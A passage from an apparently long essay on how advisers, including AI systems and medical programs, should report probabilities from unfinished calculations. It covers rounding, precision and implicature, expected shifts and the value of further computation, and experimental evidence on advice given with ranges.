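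The loss can grow when the rounded figure goes into another calculation. Replacing 12 with 10 makes the figure a sixth too low, and any product that includes it will be a sixth too low as well. If three factors in a product are each a sixth too low, the product is 42 per cent too low. In practice some figures round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel, but not reliably. Rounding also distorts small probabilities much more, since rounding to the nearest 10 per cent turns a 1 per cent risk into 0.

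A sceptic may say that if a decision depends on the difference between 10 and 12 per cent, it is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis replies that such a decision gives people a reason to improve the guess. If they can't improve it in time, the unrounded figure is still slightly better to act on.

### A true statement that misleads

A forecaster who reports a 12 per cent chance of famine but believes the chance is 30 per cent has said something false. If the forecaster does believe it is 12 per cent, the report is truthful, but the listener may wrongly conclude that the figure rests on careful study.

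The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by arguing that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful, and use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. He called a meaning conveyed this way, without being stated, a conversational implicature. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, summarise the norms he thought listeners rely on. A speaker should say only what they know to be true, give as much information as the listener needs but no more, stay relevant, and be no more complicated than necessary. By these norms, a speaker who says "12.4 per cent" must have had a reason to include the last digit, and listeners will naturally guess that the speaker has evidence for it.

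One reader of Lewis's essay objected that if they told a man in a pub there was a 12.4 per cent chance of famine in Sudan, he would take them for an expert. He might even prefer their figure to one from somebody who knew Sudan well but was less practised at expressing uncertainty.

The reply is that a speaker can cancel an implicature. "12.4 per cent, but that's a guess, and I'd expect it to move by 6 points if I worked on it this afternoon" contains no contradiction, and it removes the listener's grounds for assuming expertise. A speaker can't fix a false statement this way, because "12 per cent, but I really think it's 30" contradicts itself. Stating the expected shift therefore answers the charge of dishonesty if the listener takes it in. The reader who raised the objection still doubted that the public would.

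Rounding can mislead too. In another online discussion, someone described using a chain of rough guesses to estimate a 31.5 per cent chance for a claim in a small prediction market. They felt obliged to bid 30, although they would have bought at any price below 31. Rounding kept them from exaggerating how much they knew, but it misstated what they believed.

Stopping a calculation early raises the same problem for each kind of report. An adviser that gives the 87,653rd digit of pi a one-half chance of being even reports its credence correctly. But a user who expects the adviser to share everything useful will assume that one half is the best the adviser can do, even though another second of computing would settle the question.

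Bounds alone can mislead in the opposite direction. A doctor who heard only the medical program's range for the rare complication, 0.0007 to 0.3007, would infer that the program had no reason to favour one end, even though every subproblem it had solved gave 0.001. A range is therefore not always more honest than a single number. Some AI companies' honesty rules for their models cover misleading implications as well as false statements.

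### Experiments on precise numbers

Several experiments support the objection about the man in the pub, though they also suggest that it matters who or what produced the number.

Zhang and Schwarz asked 112 people online to guess what a shop pays for a DVD drive that it sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed on average $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Other participants were shown the same prices as the output of a computer program that had supposedly averaged the prices at three shops. They guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people read meaning into digits only when they think somebody chose them to communicate something.

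If that were true of AI advisers, they could give as many digits as they liked without misleading anyone, but the evidence is weak. Each of the four groups had only about 28 people, and the difference between retailer and program was barely statistically significant. People may also see a chatbot that answers in sentences as more like the retailer than like a program that averages prices.

*How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, an earlier paper by the same pair of psychologists, also found that people had more confidence in estimates expressed in finer units, unless they doubted that the speaker was being cooperative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues suggested precise numbers could signal confidence when people don't meet an adviser face to face.

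The evidence is less clear on whether too many digits put people off. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, gave 195 people advice of varying precision, and they tended to follow the more precise advice more. People who thought the advice was better also followed it more, which fits the idea that they took precision as a sign of quality. In price negotiations, Loschelder and colleagues (2016) found that very precise figures swayed amateurs, while experts took them as a sign of incompetence. An adviser to the general public can't rely on its users to be as suspicious as those experts.

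Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested a related worry, that any number makes a judgement look more rigorous than it is. In experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 other people, those who read probabilities as numbers were more open to gathering further information than those who read them as words, the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were right. But when participants had to produce the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. That is a reason to check a forecaster's record before relying on either their 12 per cent or their 6 points.

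None of these experiments tested whether adding a shift cancels the impression of expertise. As a compromise, a commenter suggested keeping the shift but rounding both figures, as in "roughly 10 per cent, and I'd expect to move by about 5". Lewis answered that if listeners are going to fix on whatever number they hear, it may as well be the more accurate one. He cared less about precision in the shift, and thought "several per cent" would do. This seems right, since the shift is meant to show how rough the estimate is, and "6.2 points" would invite the same objection as the 12.4.

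An adviser may also lose more trust by overstating confidence than by understating it. In an experiment with chatbot answers, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that trust fell further when an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong than when one marked as low-confidence turned out to be right. A user who is told only "12.4 per cent" and sees it change to 25 an hour later may react similarly.

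### What an expected shift is worth

The shift also tells a user whether to wait. Suppose an action pays 1 if some claim is true and costs 1 if it is false, while doing nothing pays 0. If the probability of the claim is p, the expected value of acting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The adviser's best estimate is 0.5, so acting now is worth nothing on average. Suppose that finishing the calculation would move the estimate to 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. At 0.9 the user would act and expect to gain 0.8, and at 0.1 they would do nothing. Finishing is therefore worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. If finishing would move the estimate only to 0.45 or 0.55, the user would act at 0.55 for an expected gain of 0.1, and finishing would be worth 0.05.

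If the delay reduces the payoff by 0.1, the user should wait in the first case and decide at once in the second. The best estimate is 0.5 in both, so a user who hears only that figure can't tell which case they are in.

The expected shifts here are 0.4 and 0.05, the same as the values of finishing. They match because the current estimate is at the switch point, where the possible gains from acting later balance the possible losses. The user avoids the losses by doing nothing, and so keeps half the average size of 2p − 1. That half is the average distance between the later estimate and 0.5, which is the expected shift. With larger stakes, the value of finishing grows in proportion.

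Away from the switch point, the expected shift no longer matches the value of further work. Suppose the estimate is 0.7, so that acting now is worth 0.4, and further work would move it to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chances. The expected shift is 0.1, but the work is worth nothing because the user would act in both cases. An expected shift of 0.1 could also come from a one-in-ten chance of falling to 0.2 and a nine-in-ten chance of rising to about 0.76. The work would then be worth 0.06, because it has a one-in-ten chance of saving the user from an action worth −0.6.

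The average size of the shift is therefore not always enough. If the adviser knows the user's switch point, it should also give the chance that more work would move the estimate past that point, and how far past. Otherwise it can list the main possible later estimates and the chance of each, as Friedman and Zeckhauser did in their imaginary reports on the compound.

### Why the movements must average out to zero

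The expected shift measures how far an adviser expects its estimate to move, whether up or down. If upward movements count as positive and downward ones as negative, the movements it expects should average out to zero, as they do in Friedman and Zeckhauser's imaginary reports.

Suppose the famine forecaster will read a harvest report that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good report would lower the chance of famine to 6 per cent, and a bad one would raise it to 18. The chance before reading is the average of the two,

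0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.12.

The forecaster's current estimate already includes what they think the report might contain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the principle as "my current beliefs are *already* a mixture of my expected future beliefs".

A bet shows the problem with giving an estimate that the adviser expects to raise later. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if there is a famine. An adviser whose estimate is 0.6 should be willing to sell the ticket for 60 cents. But if it also expects its estimate to average 0.7 tomorrow, it would be selling the ticket for 10 cents less than it expects to value it at then. If it trusts tomorrow's estimate, it should raise today's to 0.7.

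Lewis has another example that needs care here. A forecaster gives 0.37 and adds that after an hour's thought they would expect to go "up or down by a factor of 2". That means 0.74 or 0.185. If the two were equally likely, the average would be about 0.46, and the forecaster should already be at 0.46. For the average to be 0.37, the chance q of going up must satisfy

0.74q + 0.185(1 − q) = 0.37,

which gives q = 1/3. The statement is consistent only if down is twice as likely as up, and few listeners would guess that. "Up or down by 6 points" is safer, since equal movements in points balance when they are equally likely. The phrase also fails for any estimate above 0.5, because doubling it would give a probability greater than 1.

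### Whether a limited reasoner can meet the condition

The usual proof of the averaging rule assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Such a reasoner would have no unfinished calculations, so it isn't obvious that the rule applies to an adviser that has some.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this rule, which they call "No Expected Net Update", for their algorithm, which learns by thinking for longer as well as from new facts. Over time, the algorithm learns to set its current credence in a statement equal to the credence it expects to have on a chosen later day. This shows that the rule makes sense for unfinished calculation. Like their other guarantees, though, it holds in the long run, and today's estimate may not satisfy it.

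Language models have fallen short of it in practice. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how the belief will change as the model reasons. (A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current one.) A second model read each step of the reasoning and gave the expressed belief a score from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

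change in belief = a + b × starting belief,

in which the slope b should be 0 if the rule holds. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. In other words, the higher a belief was to begin with, the more it tended to rise, or the less it tended to fall.

The average slope on forecasting questions was 0.037, so a model that started with a belief 10 points higher tended to move up about 0.4 points more at each step of reasoning. That is small, but it could add up over a long chain of reasoning. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old, but the experiment is still unusually relevant to calculations stopped early because the models had no outside source of information while they reasoned.

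He and colleagues also found that forecasts were worse where the starting belief more strongly predicted the change. This matters for the advice to "rise now", which assumes the later estimate will be better. Someone who expects to feel sure after six drinks that they can drive home safely shouldn't become surer of it before drinking. If a model's reasoning tends to reinforce its first opinion, its developer should fix the reasoning instead of moving the first answer further in the same direction. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) takes a related approach, using the averaging rule to test whether a model's belief stays stable as it generates a series of answers.

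The rule can also expose a bad method of choosing a single figure, such as taking the midpoint, 0.15, for the rare complication. The solved subproblems give reason to expect that the next answers will also be near 0.001, and each such answer would lower the midpoint. If an adviser can predict that its estimate will fall by nearly 0.15, then 0.15 isn't its best estimate.

### Wide ranges with small shifts

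The table shows why the width of the guaranteed bounds is not a reliable substitute for the expected shift. All four calculations have a best estimate of 0.5, and the first three are invented. The likely results come from records of similar runs, except for the digit of pi, where the adviser knows it won't get far enough to learn anything.

| Guaranteed bounds | Width | Likely estimate after the work on offer | Expected shift |
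|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 or 0.55, equally likely | 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 or 0.55, equally likely | 0.05 |
| 0 to 1 (is the 10^100th digit of pi even?) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two calculations have the same bounds, but with a delay penalty of 0.1, only the first is worth finishing. More work on the digit of pi would gain the least, although its bounds are the widest.

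Width does limit the shift. If the best estimate is a distance a above the lower bound and b below the upper one, further calculation can produce an expected shift of at most

2ab / (a + b),

and it reaches this only if the finished answer is certain to lie at one end or the other. For an estimate in the middle of the range, the limit is half the width. The medical program, with bounds of 0.53 and 0.83 and a midpoint of 0.68, could not consistently claim an expected shift of more than 0.15 from finishing. A narrow range therefore does show that more calculation has little to offer, but a wide one doesn't show that it has a lot.

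New evidence can move a probability outside the range left by unfinished computation. If a diagnostic network has finished its calculation at 0.5, that range has a width of 0, but a blood test might still move the probability to 0.05 or 0.95.

The amount of work matters as much as the kind. Halfway through a one-shot calculation, such as finding the 87,653rd digit of pi, the adviser's estimate will still be 0.5, and at the end it will be 0 or 1, so the expected shift is 0 over the first half of the time and 0.5 over the whole. An adviser that quoted only the shift for a short extension would persuade the user to give up on a calculation worth finishing. It should quote the shift for the time the user can spare, and mention if waiting somewhat longer would settle the question.

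## Experiments on advice given with and without a range

Accurate bounds and an honest expected shift don't help a reader who can't use them. A common worry is that people want one number and will distrust or ignore an adviser who gives a range. Obama's complaint of confusion seems to fit that worry, though he was listening to a room full of people who disagreed, not to one adviser giving a range. Psychologists have tested the worry more directly.

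### Hesitant advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, and when they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions, however, that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

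Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured whether people acted on advice, rather than whether they liked the adviser, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. They registered their methods in advance. In a typical study, American football fans predicted how many points two teams would score in total, then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some read only that the model's best prediction was 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and 60. For each game, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and accurate predictions earned a bonus.

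In seven of the 12 studies, people followed the advice significantly more when it came with an interval. In four others they followed it more, but the difference could have been due to chance, and in one they followed it slightly less. For five of the studies, the table shows the share of predictions for which people chose the adviser's figure over their own.

| What people predicted | Participants | Adviser | Best guess only | Best guess with interval |
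|---|---|---|---|---|
| A basketball team's points | 377 | Model | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Hits in a baseball game | 1,076 | Model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Hits in a baseball game (random advice) | 1,233 | Human | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Points in a football game | 3,842 | Model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Preferences of 100 strangers | 1,959 | Human | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) |

Adding a range had a small overall effect, about 3 percentage points. With or without one, people usually kept their own prediction, even though the model was more accurate on average in every study where the psychologists had designed the advice to be good. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a range makes people less likely to use advice, but weaker evidence that adding one will persuade many more people to use it.

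The study with random advice shows that a range can make people follow advice more often without helping them decide well. The adviser's figures were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were better on average. Participants still chose the random number more often when it came with an interval, which probably cost them money. In another baseball study, some people got good advice and others got random advice, and the interval had about the same effect on both groups. A doctor using the medical program may likewise put more trust in a network with the wrong disease rates because it reports bounds.

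People also paid little attention to the width of the interval. In the study about strangers' preferences, the 75 per cent interval extended 5 or 6 people on each side of the best guess and the 95 per cent interval extended 7 to 10, yet participants followed the advice equally often with either. They seem to have taken any interval of reasonable size as a sign that the adviser had thought about uncertainty.

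They did use the limits to check their own predictions. When someone's guess about the strangers fell outside the 95 per cent interval, they were more likely to take the adviser's figure if they saw the interval (46 per cent) than if they didn't (36 per cent). When their guess fell inside, they were slightly less likely to take it if they saw the interval (28 per cent, against 32), though that difference could be due to chance. A study about deaths from COVID-19, in which people could revise their prediction after seeing a model's, found a similar split. People whose first prediction was inside the model's interval moved 43 per cent of the way to its best guess when they saw only that guess, and 37 per cent when they also saw the interval. People whose first prediction was outside it moved 49 per cent of the way when they saw only the best guess, and 56 per cent when they also saw the interval.

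Gaertig and Simmons describe these comparisons as exploratory, but the pattern makes sense, and guaranteed bounds should suit it well. Suppose a doctor estimates the chance of respiratory failure at 0.4, and the program reports 0.68. The doctor can't tell from that number alone whether the finished calculation could still give 0.4. If the program adds that the final figure must lie between 0.53 and 0.83, the doctor learns that it will be higher than their own estimate and can ask why.

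Every interval in the 2023 studies came with a best guess, so the results support giving both but provide no evidence about giving a range alone. The participants were Americans recruited online, and they didn't learn whether their predictions had come true. Gaertig and Simmons also warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may prefer an expert who adds a clear recommendation.

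### Trust in published figures

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on whether a range makes people trust a published fact less. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop with the range could be due to chance, but the drop with the vague sentence was clear.

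When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, giving a range with an estimate lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The researchers add that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable. Someone who had assumed that an unemployment figure was exact ought to rely on it less after learning that it isn't.

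In their third experiment, about 1,200 people read a news story saying that unemployment had fallen, with the size of the fall given in one of eight formats. A range with no estimate, "between 17,000 and 215,000", lowered trust in the number by about half a point compared with a plain "116,000". Giving both, as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", made almost no difference. This is the most direct evidence here for giving a best estimate along with a range, but it is weak. "116,000 (±99,000)" has the same estimate and limits, and it also lowered trust by about half a point, so the missing estimate can't be the whole explanation. With roughly 150 people per format, some of these differences may also not be real. A later experiment on migration figures found no significant loss of trust with either "±" or a written range.

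In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width again mattered little, with no significant change in how uncertain people thought the number was. They suggest that without context, readers couldn't tell whether the range was large or small. A user who sees that a stopped calculation left a range 0.3 wide is likely to have the same difficulty. Comparing the range with a switch point, as in the beach example, would provide some of the missing context.

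The researchers then tested a range on visitors to the BBC News website, which ran a story on 15 October 2019 that unemployment had risen from 3.8 to 3.9 per cent. Each visitor saw either the plain figure, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as the other readers did. The researchers didn't ask whether readers noticed that the range included the old figure of 3.8, which meant unemployment might not have risen. In the two online experiments that tested the word "estimated" or "around", readers didn't perceive the number as any less certain, so an adviser that only calls its figure an estimate probably doesn't tell its users much.

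### Deciding whether to salt the roads

Trust is only indirectly related to good decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation from the psychologist Susan Joslyn's laboratory, measured the quality of decisions in money. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 virtual nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting is the better choice when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17 per cent.

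One group saw only a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of nights out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, which always followed the 17 per cent rule. If the forecast is 35°F with a 20 per cent chance of freezing, leaving the roads untreated costs 0.2 × $6,000 = $1,200 on average, so the manager should salt, but someone who sees only "35°F" could easily think the roads are safe.

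LeClerc calculated how much more per night each group's choices would cost in the long run than the best possible choices. The table gives the results for students who began with the more accurate forecasts, which were off by 3.3°F on average, and then moved to forecasts with twice the error.

| Forecast | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
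| With recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| With percentage chance | $91 | $355 |
| With chance out of 100 nights | $89 | $320 |

The students who saw a chance of freezing lost about a third less than those who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. On the nights LeClerc compared, the risk of freezing rose as the forecasts became less accurate. The students who saw the chance of freezing rightly salted more often, while the others salted less often, perhaps because they had stopped believing the forecasts.

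The benefit was not robust, however. Among students who began with the inaccurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference. LeClerc also left out half the nights from these comparisons because many students had run out of virtual money by the end. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 per cent, so that salting was only just worthwhile, students who saw the chance salted less often than the others. Of 155 students who saw a chance of freezing, only two said they had compared the cost of salt with the penalty. The average cutoff among those who named one was about 27 to 31 per cent, well above the 17 per cent at which salting became worthwhile.

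An adviser should therefore not assume that users will work out their own switch point. The recommendation used the correct switch point every time, but it didn't help significantly either, because students often ignored it. The doctor might also ignore Protos, which as designed would give a recommendation and perhaps no probability. Telling the manager "There is a 20 per cent chance of freezing, and salting pays above 17 per cent" would give both the advice and a reason to take it.

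The students who did best in the experiment saw a single number for the chance of freezing, with no range around it, so the result is not evidence against single numbers in general. As Friedman and Zeckhauser argued, one probability is enough for a single choice like this. The students who saw only a temperature had a best estimate that left out the chance of freezing. The repair estimate of 1,100 also left out the chance of crossing the threshold that mattered. Most of the students who saw only a temperature seem to have known that something was missing. Among those who named a cutoff, the average was about 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they were adding their own margin.

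### Ranges that people misread

A range of temperatures can also help, but people often misunderstand it. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that participants overestimated the chances involved, so their separate estimates added up to more than 100 per cent. Some also mistook a picture of the range for a definite forecast. Overestimating the chances was not consistently related to how good people's decisions were, and Grounds and colleagues suggest that people without an advanced education can benefit from interval forecasts they don't fully understand.

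In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli call the mistake people make with pictures of a range a "deterministic construal error". For example, someone might read a bar from 30°F to 40°F as the night's low and the day's high, when it shows only the possible values of the low. Grounds and colleagues eliminated the error in their experiment by leaving out the picture. A doctor could similarly misread a bar from 0.53 to 0.83 on a bedside screen as a forecast that the patient's risk will rise.

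The width of a range may also affect people's decisions, and this danger is more serious for guaranteed bounds. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people decided whether to cut off the electricity before high winds could start a fire. They were more cautious when a chart showed a 95 per cent interval for the wind speed than when it showed a 50 per cent interval, possibly because many only checked whether the band crossed the danger line.

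The payments in Fygenson and colleagues' own version of the task make it possible to work out how costly that shortcut is. Participants earned 5 cents for a correct choice, paid 2 cents whenever they cut the power, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind passed 50 miles an hour. If p is the chance of such a wind, leaving the power on is worth

5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

cents on average, and cutting it is worth 5p − 2. The two are equal at p = 0.35. With a symmetrical 50 per cent interval, a quarter of the possible wind speeds are above the band, so someone who cuts the power whenever the band crosses the line will do so once p passes 0.25. That is fairly close to 0.35. With a 95 per cent interval, the same person will cut the power once p passes 0.025, which is far too cautious.

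Guaranteed bounds exclude only values the calculation has ruled out, so they will reach the decision threshold even more often. Suppose a doctor ventilates any patient whose probability range reaches the treatment threshold of 0.7. The medical program's range is 0.45 to 0.95 after it solves one subproblem and 0.53 to 0.83 after two. The doctor would ventilate in both cases, although two of the three ways of estimating the probability after the second subproblem put it below 0.7. Reporting a best estimate with the bounds would give the doctor some protection against this, as would a narrower range based on earlier runs.

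Fygenson and colleagues also tested labels that described the forecaster's confidence as low or high, in three experiments with 923 people in total. The labels changed people's decisions, as did several designs that used colour or transparency instead of words. But the researchers had set the outcomes to match the chances shown in the chart, so the labels did not help predict them. Friedman and Zeckhauser had objected to such labels because they have no bearing on whether to take a gamble, and these results suggest that they influence people's decisions anyway.

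### Hedges and probabilities from AI advisers

AI systems that answer in sentences can hedge in words, and whether this helps depends heavily on when they do it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person who can't see the board describes a piece, and an AI system picks it out and places it. They showed 210 people recordings of such moves and asked whether they would accept each one. When the system gave its usual messages, which often just repeated the instruction, people accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

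Poelitz and colleagues then added an exact description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about moves they knew were wrong. People accepted only 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. No real adviser knows which of its answers are wrong, so in another version the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which identified wrong moves only slightly better than chance. People deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. The researchers concluded that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made users accept fewer answers but did not make the users more accurate.

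These hedges concerned which piece the person meant, and thinking longer would not always have settled that. But an adviser that stops calculating early also has to choose when to warn its users, and the width of its bounds is a poor basis for that choice. The medical program's bounds have the same width for every node, so a warning shown whenever the width passed 0.2 would appear for every question about the patient or for none. It would be better to base the warning on the chance that more work would change the decision, if the adviser has records from which to estimate it.

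Replacing a bare answer with a probability doesn't always help either. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. After a round of practice with the right answers, they saw predictions from an AI model that was right about 94 per cent of the time. Some saw only its classifications, some saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, and some saw probabilities too cautious for such an accurate model. The novices then judged new cells without the AI.

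Only the overly cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. Average error on the researchers' measure, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. It barely changed for people who saw well-calibrated probabilities or classifications alone. Accuracy improved about equally in all three groups. People who saw the cautious figures apparently learned to be less extreme in general rather than learning which cells deserved more doubt.

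The test came after the AI was gone, so the experiment measured teaching rather than advice. A developer might still take the result as a reason to make an adviser sound less sure than it is, for the user's good. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects doing this covertly and says that the calibrated probability should remain available. It also cites work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI's help when the AI's stated confidence was more extreme than it should have been. Understating confidence may therefore help people learn, while overstating it may help them decide, which is a good practical reason for an adviser to report what it believes.

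### Ranges from unfinished database queries

In most of these experiments, the uncertainty came from missing evidence, such as the result of a game that hadn't been played yet. Research on large databases comes closer to the case of unfinished computation. Averaging a billion records may take a long time, so some programs show a running average while they are still reading. This uncertainty is computational, because the database already holds every record and the program needs only more computing time to find the exact answer. However, the program usually reports the uncertainty as statistical error bars rather than guaranteed bounds.

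Fisher and colleagues showed professional analysts such running averages with confidence intervals. *Progressive Analytics* (2016) reports that the analysts found them useful and could make some decisions early, but that interpreting the intervals remained difficult. *Progressive Data Science* (2018) describes a later study in which analysts using a program that shows partial results understood when to decide and when to wait. It also reports that people who got partial results every 1 to 5 seconds explored data about as attentively as people who got instant answers, whereas delays of more than 10 seconds hurt their attention. For these users, early answers were useful for holding their attention as well as for making decisions.

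How the program draws the uncertainty also matters. *ParcoursVis* (2025) reports that a test of four designs for bar charts that update during a calculation found only two effective. It also cites a division of partial results into three stages: early results that are too noisy to trust, mature results that are settling down, and definitive results that may not be worth the wait. An analyst who sees only the current number can't tell which stage it belongs to.

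*Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes a program that repeats a statistical analysis under many different assumptions and shows the estimate so far as a line chart, inside a band for the 95 per cent confidence interval. The user can move on when the line is steady and the band is narrow and excludes some critical value, such as zero. The chart shows how the estimate has changed as well as its range, which is more than most solvers or chess engines show at a glance. But someone who keeps watching a 95 per cent interval and stops the first time it excludes zero will be wrong more often than the 5 per cent suggests, because each look is another chance to be misled by random variation. Guaranteed bounds don't have this problem, because an option they have ruled out stays ruled out.

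None of these experiments gave people the result of the same unfinished calculation as a single number, as bounds, and as both, and then measured how well they decided. Such a test would also need to let people pay for more computing time, because a single number is least adequate for deciding whether to do that.

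## Asking language models for a range of probability

When a user chooses a faster answer, a chatbot stops calculating early, and more computing might have changed its answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the user waits longer and pays more. Developers measure these steps in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about chip design, reports that every provider now sells reasoning effort as a setting. Raising the effort of one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 25 to 100 lifted its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

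The medical program could calculate limits on how far its answer might change because it had a list of unsolved subproblems and the weight of each. A chatbot has no such list, and its half-finished chain of reasoning doesn't determine how many steps remain or how much they matter. If it reports that a probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8, that range is a judgement, more like the 40 to 75 per cent for Sally's guess than the medical program's proved bounds of 0.53 to 0.83. The judgement may be good, and researchers can test it, but there is no proof that the finished answer will fall within the range. A chatbot can report proved bounds if it runs an optimisation solver and copies the output, so it should tell the user which kind of range it is giving.

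### A prompt for two probabilities

Language models asked for a single probability tend to give an extreme one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites findings that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80 and 100 per cent, and that reasoning models rarely give intermediate values. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), Yang, Muandet and colleagues instead asked models to give each candidate answer a lower probability, which the prompt defined as the smallest the model considered plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considered defensible. When a question came without answer options, the model first listed the possible answers itself.

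The prompt also required the lower probabilities of all the candidates to add up to no more than 1, because only one candidate is supposed to be right. Lower probabilities of 0.6 for England and 0.5 for Wales, for example, would put the total at 1.1 or more, which is impossible. A program checked the sum and repeated the request if the total was too high.

Yang and colleagues measure uncertainty about one answer by the width of its range, and uncertainty about a whole question by 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. When 0.3 of the weight in the medical program was unsolved, the lower limits for normal breathing, mild distress and respiratory failure added up to 0.7, so the formula gives exactly the unsolved weight. For a chatbot, it gives the share of belief that the model has left unassigned, which is the model's own estimate and doesn't come from a count of unfinished work.

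The check catches only contradictions. Suppose a user asks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and a model gives each answer a probability of 0.45 to 0.55. The lower limits total 0.9, so the report passes. The range is reasonable as a statement of belief, but it would be false if the model called it guaranteed bounds, because the finished calculation will give each answer a probability of 0 or 1.

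In the ensemble version, several models, or several runs of one model, each give a single probability for every candidate, and the lowest and highest figures become the ends of the range. The resulting credal set is made from disagreement, like the figures Obama heard from his advisers. It has the weakness Morell worried about, because the range will be narrow and wrong if all the runs share a mistake.

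### A letter puzzle with a hidden rule

Yang and colleagues built a puzzle that let them control how much the model knew, to test whether the widths of its ranges meant anything. They gave gpt-5-mini pairs of letter strings in which a hidden rule turned the first string into the second. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then shifted the order of the letters by one place. The model had to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a new string. The researchers also put some output letters in lower case at random, but ignored case when they marked the answers.

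They ran the puzzle 25 times for each number of examples. With a quarter of the letters in lower case, the model made fewer errors as it saw more examples, and the width of its stated range closely tracked the drop in errors. But when the model gave its confidence as a single number, it kept reporting high uncertainty even as its answers improved.

The researchers then fixed the number of examples at 80 and varied the share of lower-case letters from none to half. As that share increased, the uncertainty in the single number rose steadily, while the width of the range hardly changed. The width was the better guide to whether the model had learned the rule, because the uncertainty in the single number reflected both the model's ignorance and random variation in capitalization, which could not make an answer wrong.

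### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The same researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three collections, running each test five times. One collection, MMLU-Pro, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers took open questions with only one accepted answer from the other two, MAQA and AmbigQA.

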